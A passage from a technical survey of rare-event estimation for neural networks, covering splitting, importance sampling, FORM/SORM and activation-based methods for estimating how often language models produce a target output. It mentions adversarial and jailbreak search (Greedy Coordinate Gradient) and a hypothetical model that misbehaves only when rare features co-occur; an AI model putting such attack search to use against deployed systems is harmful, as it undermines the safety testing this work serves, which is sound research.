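The bias can arise when failing images lie in two separate parts of the ball. Suppose a wide slope of gradually rising scores leads to the first part, while the second is larger but scores around it stay low until very close to its edge. The early rounds keep images on the slope and discard nearly everything near the second part. If the moves are too short to cross the low-scoring region, later rounds never reach the second part, and the estimate covers only the first. Repeated runs will usually give almost the same number, so a small spread between them does not show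 that the estimate is right.

Webb and colleagues measured the bias on the collision network by comparing splitting with naive sampling for failures with probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.25 or 0.5 increased the bias. In theory, a larger ρ reduces the random error because fewer samples are discarded each round. In the worked example, ρ = 0.5 would lower the ideal error from 7.5% to 4.6%, but it would take 21 rounds of moves instead of six and more than triple the computation. Each round starts from the samples left by the previous one, so with more rounds, flaws in the moves have more chances to build up.

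The number of moves per round made little difference at ρ = 0.1, where even 100 worked well, but it mattered a lot at larger values of ρ. Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 had no visible effect. More samples reduce random error, but they don't remove the bias that results when all of them move too slowly.

A score with only a few possible values causes a different problem. Suppose a judge gives almost every reply the lowest grade. The top tenth then includes replies with that grade, so the level equals the lowest grade. Every reply survives, the factor is 1, and the next round starts no closer to failure than the first.

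### Testing a limit with two samples

Often a developer only needs to know whether the failure probability is below some limit. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a statistical test for this. The user sets a critical probability p_c and an error rate α. If a network's failure probability is above p_c, the test should certify it with probability at most α.

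They used a variant of splitting, also from Guyader and colleagues, that replaces only the lowest-scoring sample in each round. The replacement starts as a copy of one of the other samples and then makes t random moves, staying above the current level. With perfect moves, the number of replacements before all N samples are failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). Rarer failures take more replacements, so a long run without reaching failure is evidence that p is small.

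For N = 2 and p_c = 10⁻¹⁰, the mean number of replacements when p = p_c is 2 × 23.03 ≈ 46, with a standard deviation of about 7. The test certifies the network if 64 rounds pass without both samples failing, which happens at most 1% of the time when p is 10⁻¹⁰ or more. For p_c = 10⁻³⁰, the number of rounds rises only to 167. This calculation is exact even for two samples, whereas the error formula for ordinary splitting assumes a large N.

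Using so few samples reduces computation but makes the test imprecise. Under the same Poisson distribution, a network with a failure probability of 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the allowed limit, passes only about 13% of the time with N = 2. With N = 20 it passes about 96% of the time, but the test then takes up to 512 rounds. Two samples are also too few to measure p. Each replacement halves the estimate, and the number of replacements typically varies by seven, which changes the estimate by a factor of more than 100.

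Tit and colleagues say their method takes four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues. That figure compares single rounds, in which Tit's method makes 50 moves for one sample and Webb's makes about 1,000 moves for each of 1,000 samples. But Tit's method needs more rounds. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it needs at most 3,200 model runs and Webb's needs roughly ten million, a factor of about 3,000. Tit's method also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

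To make moves possible for many kinds of noise, they represent the noise as a list of Gaussian random numbers. For uniform pixel noise, they convert each Gaussian number into its rank between 0 and 1 and stretch the result to the permitted range. A move replaces the current list X with

(X + sZ) / √(1 + s²),

where Z is a fresh list of Gaussian numbers and s controls the size of the step. The new list has the same distribution as the old one, so the algorithm only has to check that the score stays above the level.

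They first compared the test with formal verification on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They checked five properties on each of its 45 networks, for a total of 225 cases, and set p_c to 10⁻⁵⁰. The test certified all 107 cases the verifier had proved safe. Of the 112 the verifier had found unsafe, it rejected 103 and wrongly certified nine. It gave an answer in the remaining six, which the verifier had left undecided.

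Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to failures rarer than 10⁻⁵⁰, and they got the same decisions in ten repeated runs. They may be right, but samples stuck in the wrong part of the input space could produce the same errors just as consistently. The guarantee on α assumes perfect moves, and the experiment used 40 moves per replacement. Tit and colleagues prove that the error from imperfect moves shrinks exponentially as the number of moves, t, grows, but they don't prove that 40 is enough for these networks.

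They compared the test on handwritten digits with DeepPoly, a fast verifier that can prove many images robust but misses some that are. With a limit of 10⁻³⁵, the test certified 99% of images at a noise radius of 0.015, while DeepPoly proved 82% robust. At a radius of 0.1, the test certified 85% and DeepPoly proved 22%. So for most images at the larger radius, random noise almost never causes a failure, but DeepPoly could not prove that an attacker could not find one.

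The test also scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ and a radius of 0.02, it certified ResNet50, a 50-layer network, on 81% of 100 images. This took about 1,500 model runs and 34 seconds per image. At radius 0.06, it certified 59% and took less time because it stops as soon as both samples fail.

### Following the gradient

The moves so far go in random directions. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can provide better directions by computing the gradient of the score, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the score fastest. Webb and colleagues and Tit and colleagues both suggested using gradients to speed up the moves, and Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) did so in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*.

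Gradient-based moves need a distribution that changes smoothly, but a level cuts it off abruptly. The algorithm therefore replaces the levels with gradual weights. An image with a negative score s gets the weight e^(βs), and every failing image gets the weight 1. At β = 0 all images count equally. At β = 1 an image with a score of −2.1 has a weight of 0.12, and one with a score of −0.1 has 0.90. At β = 10 the weights are about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.37. As β goes to infinity, the weight of every non-failing image approaches 0, so the average weight under the input distribution falls from 1 to the failure probability. The algorithm raises β in steps and estimates the ratio by which the average weight falls at each step. It multiplies these ratios to estimate the failure probability, just as the version with levels multiplies the surviving fractions.

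They tried two kinds of gradient-based move. A Langevin move takes one step that combines the gradient with random noise. A Hamiltonian move gives the sample a random velocity and follows its path for several steps, with the gradient acting as a force. Both end with an accept-or-reject check that keeps the distribution correct. For comparison, they also ran the same algorithm with random moves and the original splitting method of Webb and colleagues. They counted each gradient calculation as two model runs.

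On a linear model with a known failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the gradient helped when the budget of model runs was small, but the advantage vanished as the budget grew. When the failure probability was 10⁻¹², the gradient-based methods were clearly more accurate at every budget. In the table above, the choice of method also matters more as failures become rarer.

The gain was larger on a digit classifier with noise of radius 0.15. Hamiltonian moves came close to the reference value with ten moves per round. Splitting needed at least 500, and with fewer its estimates were too low. Its estimates also varied more between runs. The reference value came from a long run of the researchers' own Hamiltonian method, but splitting reached the same average with enough moves, which supports that value.

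For one ImageNet photograph and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, splitting returned zero even with many samples and moves, although the gradient-based methods found a positive failure probability. So did the version with gradual weights and random moves, though its estimates varied more between runs. The gradient therefore can't be the only reason for the improvement on that image, and the gradual weights or the different random moves probably helped too. On another photograph, with a network called MobileNetV2, random moves gave estimates that were clearly too low even with gradual weights. These underestimates make a network look safer than it is. Tit and colleagues tested only one photograph per network, so it's unclear how often splitting fails this badly on large classifiers.

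The simpler Langevin moves did as well as the Hamiltonian ones, and slightly better on the digits. A Langevin move is a Hamiltonian move with a single step, so the researchers suspect that their automatic choice of the number of steps was far from optimal.

All of these moves require small changes to an input, which are easy to make to pixels but not to the tokens of a prompt. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply splitting with Langevin moves to a language model's internal activations, which are continuous. Liu and colleagues instead copy partly written replies and let the model continue each copy at random.

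## Using an attack to aim the sampling

A gradient attack on an image classifier can often find a failing image within a few hundred steps, while splitting may need millions of model runs to reach one. The attack does not give the probability of failure, but importance sampling can estimate it by drawing noisy images around the failing one, where failures are common, and weighting them to correct for having sampled there.

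### Reweighting the samples

Let f(x) be the density of the input distribution and q(x) the density of the proposal. The failure probability is

p = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} f(x) dx = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} [f(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The second integral only multiplies and divides by q(x), which is allowed as long as q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. It is also an average over draws from q, in which a failing input counts as its weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x) and any other input counts as 0. So one can draw x₁, …, xₙ from q and estimate p by

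(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{s(xᵢ) ≥ 0}.

Suppose that one input in a million fails, and that the proposal makes every failing input 500,000 times as likely. Half the draws then fail, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate averages 10⁻⁶, the true failure probability. A hundred draws give a relative error of 10%, while naive sampling needs 10⁸ draws for the same relative error.

Weights usually differ from one failing input to the next, which adds to the error. In general, the squared relative error is

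(1/n) × (E[w² 1{s ≥ 0}] / p² − 1),

where E is the average over draws from q. The best possible proposal is the input distribution restricted to failing inputs, q(x) = f(x) 1{s(x) ≥ 0} / p. Every draw then fails and has a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because calculating the weight requires knowing p. In practice, one looks for a proposal that resembles it and has weights that are easy to calculate.

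### The nearest failing image

Take a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 to each. Suppose that the boundary between correct and failing images is flat and lies 0.5 away. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. This part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so it has to reach five standard deviations:

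p = Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z.

A typical noise vector has length 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, so a typical noisy image is eleven times as far from the original image as the nearest failing one. Nearly all of the noise is parallel to the boundary.

Now centre the proposal on the nearest failing image and keep the same σ. About half the draws fail. If z is the perpendicular part of the change in standard deviations, the weight is

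w = e^(−5z + 12.5).

At the boundary, where z = 5, the weight is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. One standard deviation further out, it is 148 times smaller. The mean squared weight of the failures, divided by p², is e²⁵ Φ(−10) / Φ(−5)² ≈ 6.7, so a relative error of 10% takes about 570 draws, compared with 3.5 × 10⁸ for naive sampling. For a boundary seven standard deviations away, p is 1.3 × 10⁻¹², and the same relative error takes about 810 draws, compared with 8 × 10¹³ for naive sampling. The number of pixels doesn't affect these figures, because the proposal leaves the distribution unchanged in directions parallel to the boundary.

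Real boundaries are curved, but they can be nearly flat. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested this on photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each photograph, they found the noise level σ at which 1% of noisy copies fail. If the boundary were flat, it would lie 2.33σ from the photograph. They then used a gradient attack to find the nearest failing image they could, and for most photographs its distance was close to this prediction. The distances deviated most for a network trained on adversarial examples, whose failing images were further away than predicted. The comparison used a failure probability of 1%, so it does not show that the boundary is still nearly flat where failures have a probability of 10⁻⁷.

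Whatever the shape of the boundary, if a share μ < 1/2 of noisy copies fails, at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failing image. With σ = 0.1 and one failure in a million, that distance is 0.48, while the noisy copies are about 5.5 from the original. Among failing regions with the same probability, one with a flat boundary is farthest from a typical noisy copy.

The gap between random noise and an attack should widen as images get larger, because the typical length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, shrank the same images to several resolutions and found that attacks consistently became easier as the resolution rose. They leave open whether the geometry of high-dimensional space explains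 this or whether the design of the networks contributes.

### A region that the samples never reach

A second flat boundary on the opposite side of the photograph, 5.1 standard deviations away, would add failures with probability Φ(−5.1) = 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, bringing the total to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. If the proposal is still centred on the first boundary, a draw has to land 10.1 standard deviations from the centre to cross the second one, which happens with probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The estimate therefore comes out near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, 37% too low.

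The estimator is still unbiased in theory. Inputs beyond the second boundary have weights above 3 × 10¹⁶, so a run that sampled one would give an enormous estimate, offsetting the underestimates from all the other runs. But such a run is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it in practice.

The sample variance doesn't reveal the problem either, because it depends only on the weights of the draws that occurred. With 570 draws, the calculated error is about 10% and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, which excludes the true value. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens whenever the second boundary is less than three times as far away as the first. As both boundaries move farther away, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error calculated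 from the samples most likely stays small.

The shortfall can be much larger than 37%. If the attack had missed a boundary only four standard deviations away, the true probability would be 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the estimate would be less than a hundredth of that.

Once both regions are known, taking half the draws around each boundary gives a 10% error with about 615 draws. The hard part is finding all the regions. Ford and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a panda. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary were flat, the nearest such image would be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. Another attack, free to produce any wrong label, found an image labelled "indri" (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away. If that boundary were flat, the network would label 38% of noisy copies "indri". Either that mistake is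 very common or the indri region's boundary is far from flat, and the distance alone is not enough to tell which.

### FORM and SORM

Reliability engineers have long used the nearest failing point to estimate how often structures fail. They first write the random inputs as independent standard Gaussian numbers, as Tit and colleagues do for pixel noise. The Gaussian density falls with distance from the centre, so the nearest failing point is also the most probable one, and engineers call it the design point or most probable failure point. If its distance is β, the first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary as flat and estimates

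p ≈ Φ(−β).

FORM requires no sampling once the point is known. The second-order method (SORM) also measures how the boundary curves at that point:

p ≈ Φ(−β) × Π (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2).

Here κᵢ is the curvature in the i-th direction along the boundary, positive if the boundary bends away from the original input and negative if it bends towards the input. The formula is most accurate when β is large and the total curvature is modest.

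For images, even a slight curvature can ruin both estimates. In the earlier example of a photograph with 3,072 pixel values, the nearest failing image is five standard deviations away. If the boundary has a curvature of 0.001 in each of the 3,071 directions along it, then at a sideways distance of r standard deviations it is 5 + 0.0005r² standard deviations away. The boundary is practically flat near the design point, but noise typically carries an image about 55 standard deviations sideways, where the boundary is about 6.5 standard deviations away.

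| Shape of the boundary | True probability | FORM | SORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Curvature 0.001, bending away | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Curvature 0.001, bending towards | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Importance sampling handles this curvature much better because it runs the model on every draw instead of assuming a shape. When the proposal is centred on the design point, about 3,000 draws give a 10% error in the second row.

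### When the attack is slightly off

Thales' software package *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024) offers both FORM and importance sampling for neural networks. Both methods need the most probable failure point, which the package can find using standard adversarial attacks. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, also use attacks to guide the sampling. They compared their method with FORM, SORM and cross-entropy importance sampling, which adjusts the proposal over several rounds to approach the ideal one. They report accurate estimates for a variety of networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the method depends on how effective the attack is and cannot handle very high-dimensional data such as ImageNet photographs.

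Such a method can be sensitive to which boundary point the attack finds. In the flat-boundary example, suppose the attack returns an image on the boundary three standard deviations to the side of the nearest one. Its distance from the original is √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8 standard deviations instead of 5. Most people would consider that a good attack, but centring the proposal δ standard deviations to the side multiplies the mean squared weight by e^(δ²), which here is about 8,100. Reducing the error to 10% then takes 5.4 million draws instead of 570.

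Small errors in many pixels add up to a large sideways shift. An error of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 3,071 directions makes δ about 2.8. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so the same error in each direction would make δ about 19 and multiply the mean squared weight by more than 10¹⁶⁰. This may be one reason the method fails on such images.

With weights this uneven, a few very rare draws make up most of the total, so a run that contains none of them gives an estimate that is too low. Tit and colleagues describe underestimation as a well-known tendency of rare-event methods and attribute it to this kind of variance.

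### Finding every region

The weight formula shows which failing inputs a proposal has to cover. Measure everything in standard deviations from the original input. If the proposal is centred on a failing point a, the weight of an input x is

w(x) = e^(−|a|²/2) × e^(−a·(x − a)).

The hyperplane through a, perpendicular to the line from the original input to a, divides the input space in two. For any x on the far side, a·(x − a) is positive, so the weight is below e^(−|a|²/2). A failing input on the near side, which contains the original input, can have a much larger weight. The second boundary in the earlier example lies entirely on the near side.

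Controlling the weights therefore requires a set of failing points such that every failing input lies beyond the surface through at least one of them. If the set is minimal and each point is the most probable failure beyond its own surface, the points are called dominating points. One dominating point is enough if the failing region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

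In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) find these points one at a time. They look for the most probable failing input, exclude everything beyond its surface, and repeat the search in what remains until there are no failing inputs left. They then draw samples from a mixture of Gaussians, with one centred on each point.

The search has to be exact, because an ordinary attack could overlook a region. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear once we know which units are active. Bai and colleagues use this to write the search as a mixed integer program, which has a yes-or-no variable for each unit and can be solved exactly. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, allow a similar formulation. With all the dominating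 points in the mixture, the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially as the threshold rises, compared with exponentially for naive sampling.

The guarantee is strong but hard to obtain for large models, because an exact search would determine whether the network has any failing input and is therefore at least as hard as formal verification. Bai and colleagues demonstrate the method on a classification model for a dataset from a public machine-learning collection, a much smaller problem than a modern image classifier would pose.

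The failure condition of a system such as a self-driving car in a simulator may be impossible to write as equations. Arief and colleagues designed Deep-PrAE for this case. It runs the system on a set of inputs and trains a small neural network to separate failures from safe inputs. It then finds the dominating points of the region that the network labels as failing and estimates that region's probability.

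The learned region must contain every true failure to prevent underestimates. To ensure this, Arief and colleagues assume that if an input fails, any input at least as extreme in every coordinate fails too, a property they call orthogonal monotonicity. Then if an input is safe, so is every input in the box between it and the origin. They lower the network's cutoff for failure until it labels nothing outside these boxes as safe. The jagged edge of the boxes could itself serve as the boundary, but it has many unnecessary dominating points, which make the sampling less efficient.

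The resulting estimate p̂ has a "relaxed efficiency certificate":

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ,

with a number of draws that grows only polynomially in log(1/p). In words, the estimate is unlikely to be much too low, but it may be much too high. If the small network learns the boundary badly, the upper bound stays valid and merely becomes loose.

Orthogonal monotonicity is plausible for some driving tests, where a larger disturbance is always worse, but not for pixel noise, where a larger change to every pixel may well bring an image back to the correct label. In later work on Deep Importance Sampling, Arief, Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee has limited practical use if it gives only an upper bound, and only under certain conditions.

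### Learning where an agent fails

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues had already used a learned model to choose test cases. They tested reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. Another controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell over. Each test episode started from a random condition x, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints, and chance also affected what happened during the episode.

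Let v(x) be the probability of failure from starting condition x. The mean squared weight of the failures is

∫ v(x) f(x)² / q(x) dx,

which is smallest when q(x) is proportional to f(x)√v(x). So if one condition leads to failure a hundred times as often as another, the proposal should raise its probability ten times as much. If chance plays no part, v(x) is either 0 or 1, and this is the ideal proposal from before.

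The function v(x) is unknown, and the final agent fails too rarely to provide enough data to estimate it. One humanoid agent had trained for 300,000 episodes and failed once in 110,000. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from the records of the agent's own training, since earlier versions failed more often. To sample from the proposal, they draw a starting condition from the original distribution and keep it with probability √v(x), using the network's prediction for v. They run the agent only on the conditions they keep. A prediction takes very little computation compared with an episode, so they can discard thousands of easy conditions for each one they test.

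The predictor also speeds up attack search. The tester draws many conditions and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, instead of sampling in proportion to √v(x). Across five driving agents, this found a failure in a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid agents, the medians were 33 and 110,000. The median speed-ups were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoids. Replaying the conditions that had caused failures during training was less effective, with a median of about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid agents. Estimating the failure probability takes more episodes than finding a single failure, but Uesato and colleagues report that their method was also orders of magnitude faster than naive sampling for estimation.

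Only the relative sizes of the predicted risks matter, so the proposal stays the same if the predictor overestimates every risk tenfold. But if the final agent has a weakness that its earlier versions lacked, the predictor may assign a risk near zero to the conditions that expose it. The samples will then probably miss those conditions, just as they missed the second boundary.

### Reweighting each token of a prompt

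For text, Wu and Hilton raise the probability of sampling tokens that make failure more likely, where failure again means that the model's next token is a chosen token t. They cannot centre a Gaussian on a failing prompt because tokens are discrete.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the prompt's 21 to 34 token positions independent, as they are in the original distribution, but changes the probabilities at each one. If pᵢ(x) is the original probability of token x at position i, the new probability is

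qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T),

where the score sᵢ(x) estimates how much token x at position i raises the logit of t, and T is a temperature. This temperature belongs to the proposal and has nothing to do with the model's own.

Suppose three tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and scores of 0, 1 and 4. With T = 1, the new probabilities are about 53%, 14% and 32%. With T = 0.5, the rarest token's probability rises to 95%. A lower temperature produces more failures, but it also makes the weights more uneven.

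The scores come from gradients. One can represent the token at each position as a list of 48,262 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for the rest. The gradient of t's logit with respect to this list predicts, to a linear approximation, how the logit would change if another token took that position. The score is the average of this gradient over prompts from the proposal. But the proposal itself depends on the scores, so ITGIS improves the two in turn:

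1. Set all scores to zero, which makes the proposal equal to the original distribution.
2. Calculate the new token probabilities from the current scores.
3. Draw 256 prompts from them, run the model on each, and calculate the gradients.
4. Average the gradients over the 256 prompts. Update each score to a weighted average of all the results so far, in which each earlier batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
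5. Calculate the weight of each prompt in the batch that produced t, which is the product of pᵢ/qᵢ over all positions. Add up these weights and divide by 256.
6. Return to step 2 until there are 256 batches, and average their estimates.

Step 5 uses the probabilities the batch was drawn from, not the updated ones, so every batch gives an unbiased estimate. The early batches rarely contain a failure, but the average has to include their estimates of zero.

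ITGIS works poorly when the effect of one token depends on another. Suppose a hundred tokens are possible at each position, and the model outputs t only if the last two tokens are the same. A proposal that samples each position independently can favour one matching pair, but it cannot favour all hundred without also producing thousands of mismatched pairs. If it favours only one, it will nearly always miss the other 99.

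### A random walk over whole prompts

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole prompt at once. Its proposal is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z,

where p(x) is the original probability of the prompt, M_t(x) is the logit of t, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since M_t(x) depends on all the tokens together, this proposal can favour every matching pair. The drawback is that one cannot draw from it directly, so Wu and Hilton use MCMC.

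They adapted the steps of the random walk from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that uses gradients to choose which tokens to replace in a jailbreak prompt. Starting from a prompt drawn from the original distribution, each step works as follows:

1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Calculate the gradient g of t's logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token y with probability proportional to pᵢ(y) × exp(g(y)/T), which gives a new prompt x′.
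4. Calculate r = [q(x′) φ(x | x′)] / [q(x) φ(x′ | x)], where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ from x.
5. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.

An attack would keep only the replacements that raise the logit most. The check in steps 4 and 5 makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to q in the long run, as the weights require. The unknown constant Z cancels in r, so each step needs only the logits and gradients at the two prompts. Wu and Hilton run 32 walks side by side, discard the first 1,024 steps of each, and keep the next 2,048, giving 65,536 samples in total.

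The weight of a prompt is p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T), which still contains Z. But the average of exp(−M_t(x)/T) over draws from q is exactly 1/Z, so the same samples provide an estimate of it. Substituting this estimate gives

p̂ = Σ over prompts that produce t of exp(−M_t(x)/T) / Σ over all prompts of exp(−M_t(x)/T).

If T = 1 and half the samples have a logit of 12 and produce t, while the other half have a logit of 4 and do not, the estimate is about e⁻⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁴. The denominator depends heavily on prompts with low logits, which the walk seldom visits. If the sample includes too few of them, the estimate will be too high. Wu and Hilton found that the way they estimated Z made little difference and that most of the error came from other sources. The walk can also cause error by staying in one part of the prompt space, as can happen in splitting.

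Both methods need a suitable temperature. For each method, model and input distribution, Wu and Hilton tried nine values from 0.2 to 5 and chose the one that worked best on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. These probabilities are easier to measure than those of the rarer tokens in their main tests. In the main tests, both methods beat naive sampling with a similar number of model runs.

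Wu and Hilton observe that any method of searching for attacks can be used for importance sampling if one can calculate the weights. This condition is hard to meet. For example, nobody can calculate the weights for jailbreaks written by hand, because nobody can write down the distribution they are drawn from. If the search finds no prompt that produces the failure, the estimate is zero even if such prompts exist.

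## Estimating from activations, without finding a failing input

Importance sampling returns zero unless it finds an input that makes the model fail, and for some models no practical search could find one. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits, and nobody knows a way to find a text with a given hash that is much faster than trying texts one by one. In Hilton's version, the failure is a hash that starts with a long string of zeros. If the bits behave like fair coin flips, the probability of 128 zeros is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Suppose the input distribution makes 2¹⁴⁸ texts equally likely. About a million of them should then have such a hash, and the true probability should be within about 0.1% of 2⁻¹²⁸, so we can estimate the failure probability accurately even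 though we have no practical way to find a failing text.

Hilton also described a case closer to a real model. Suppose that three neurons each detect one detail of a document, such as the president's name, and that the model misbehaves only if all three fire. If each fires on one document in a thousand, and they fire independently, the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. Someone who can see this structure can calculate that probability without finding a document that makes all three fire. But the calculation depends on independence: if the neurons always fire together, the probability is 10⁻³, and if two of them never fire together, it is zero.

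Wu and Hilton's first methods of this kind are much cruder. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its activations or logits, and estimate the failure probability from the tail of that distribution. They call this activation extrapolation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did the work, describes it in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* as a way to cope with failures that are too hard to find.

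### Fitting a single Gaussian

The simplest version is Gaussian Logit Difference. Wu and Hilton record the score, again the logit of the target token t minus the largest other logit, on 65,536 random prompts. If the scores follow a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the failure probability is Φ(μ/σ). With μ = −12 and σ = 2, for example, it is Φ(−6), or about 10⁻⁹.

This estimate depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If the high scores spread out as though σ were 2.2, the probability would be 25 times higher. We can't determine the tail's shape from the samples, because 65,536 Gaussian draws seldom include a value more than about four standard deviations above the mean. Wu and Hilton tested a similar formula with four constants fitted to known probabilities, and even this did little better than guessing the same number for every token.

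According to Hilton, the Gaussian fitted to the bulk of the logits did not describe their tails well, and the useful property was that a Gaussian vector can be split into independent parts. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses this split without assuming that the distribution is Gaussian.

### Recombining parts of activations

The last step of the language models in these experiments multiplies a vector of 512 activations by a fixed matrix to get 48,262 logits. QLD works with these vectors:

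1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activation vector v for each.
2. Calculate the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors, find a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ, and replace each v with u = A⁻¹(v − μ). This is called whitening. Each of the 512 new coordinates has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two of them are correlated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, and call its direction d.
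4. Split each u into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Add every a to every b, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Count the synthetic vectors that make the model output t, and divide by n².

With n = 65,536, step 5 turns 65,536 model runs into 4.3 billion synthetic vectors.

The vector in step 3 corresponds to the design point in FORM, since it is the most probable failing activation if the whitened activations are Gaussian. For each rival token, t has the larger logit on one side of a flat surface, so the region where t beats every rival is convex. The algorithm repeatedly moves the vector to the nearest point that satisfies a condition it violates, and shrinks it by 1% whenever it satisfies all of them. This search doesn't require running the model, so a failing activation can be easy to find even when a failing prompt is not.

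Convexity also speeds up the counting, because for a given b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval. After sorting the a's, one can count those in the interval by finding its two ends in the sorted list. The whole count takes little more time than going through the n samples once.

QLD can use the same samples for every target token, whereas importance sampling needs new ones for each. It also doesn't require the probability of any prompt, so it would work for prompts written by another model.

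### How much the pairs help

Suppose that a and b are independent standard Gaussian numbers, and that the model fails when αa + βb exceeds z, where α and β are not negative and α² + β² = 1. The largest of n Gaussian draws is roughly √(2 ln n), so the largest value that any pair can reach is roughly (α + β)√(2 ln n). The threshold z for a failure probability of p is roughly √(2 ln(1/p)). Setting the two equal gives the number of samples at which failing pairs start to appear:

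n ≈ p^(−1/(α + β)²).

| What the failure depends on | Samples needed | Samples for p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Only a | p⁻¹ | 10⁹ |
| b twice as much as a | p^(−5/9) | 10⁵ |
| a and b equally | p^(−1/2) | 3 × 10⁴ |

If only a matters, pairing it with different b's adds no information, and QLD is no better than naive sampling. If a and b matter equally, the gain is quadratic. The expected number of failing pairs at 3 × 10⁴ samples is only about one, so an accurate estimate takes more samples. Wu and Hilton chose a budget of 65,536 model runs because its square is above 10⁹, while naive sampling with the same budget would almost never find a failure.

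An even split is hard because a has one dimension and b has 511. Along most directions, a would hardly affect the output. Wu and Hilton tried several candidates before choosing the direction of the shortest failing vector.

### Uncorrelated parts that are not independent

Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, but QLD needs them to be independent. Suppose the model fails when (a + b)/√2 exceeds 6. If a and b are independent standard Gaussians, the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. Now suppose b equals a or −a, depending on a coin flip. The two are still uncorrelated, but half the time they add up to 2a, so the true failure probability is 5.5 × 10⁻⁶. QLD combines values of a and b from different samples, so it still gives about 10⁻⁹, which is more than 5,000 times too low.

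The estimate can also be too high. Suppose that on half the prompts a is zero and b is Gaussian with variance 2, while on the other half b is zero and a is Gaussian with variance 2. The true probability is again 10⁻⁹. But in a quarter of the synthetic vectors neither part is zero, which never happens in a real one, and the estimate averages 2.8 × 10⁻⁶.

This bias does not shrink as n grows, unlike the error from an uneven split. When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with far more samples, its accuracy improved at first but levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption is the main problem. Parulekar and Liu find that QLD mostly overestimates the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. They think the large outliers typical of language-model activations remain after whitening and distort the recombined vectors.

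Part of the error in the original results came from a bug. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in the code that searches for the shortest failing vector but did not expect them to matter. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the same routine, and QLD's results improved.

### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu's own method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), does not recombine activations. It assumes an explicit distribution for them, called the prior, and uses multilevel splitting to estimate how much of that distribution lies in the failing region:

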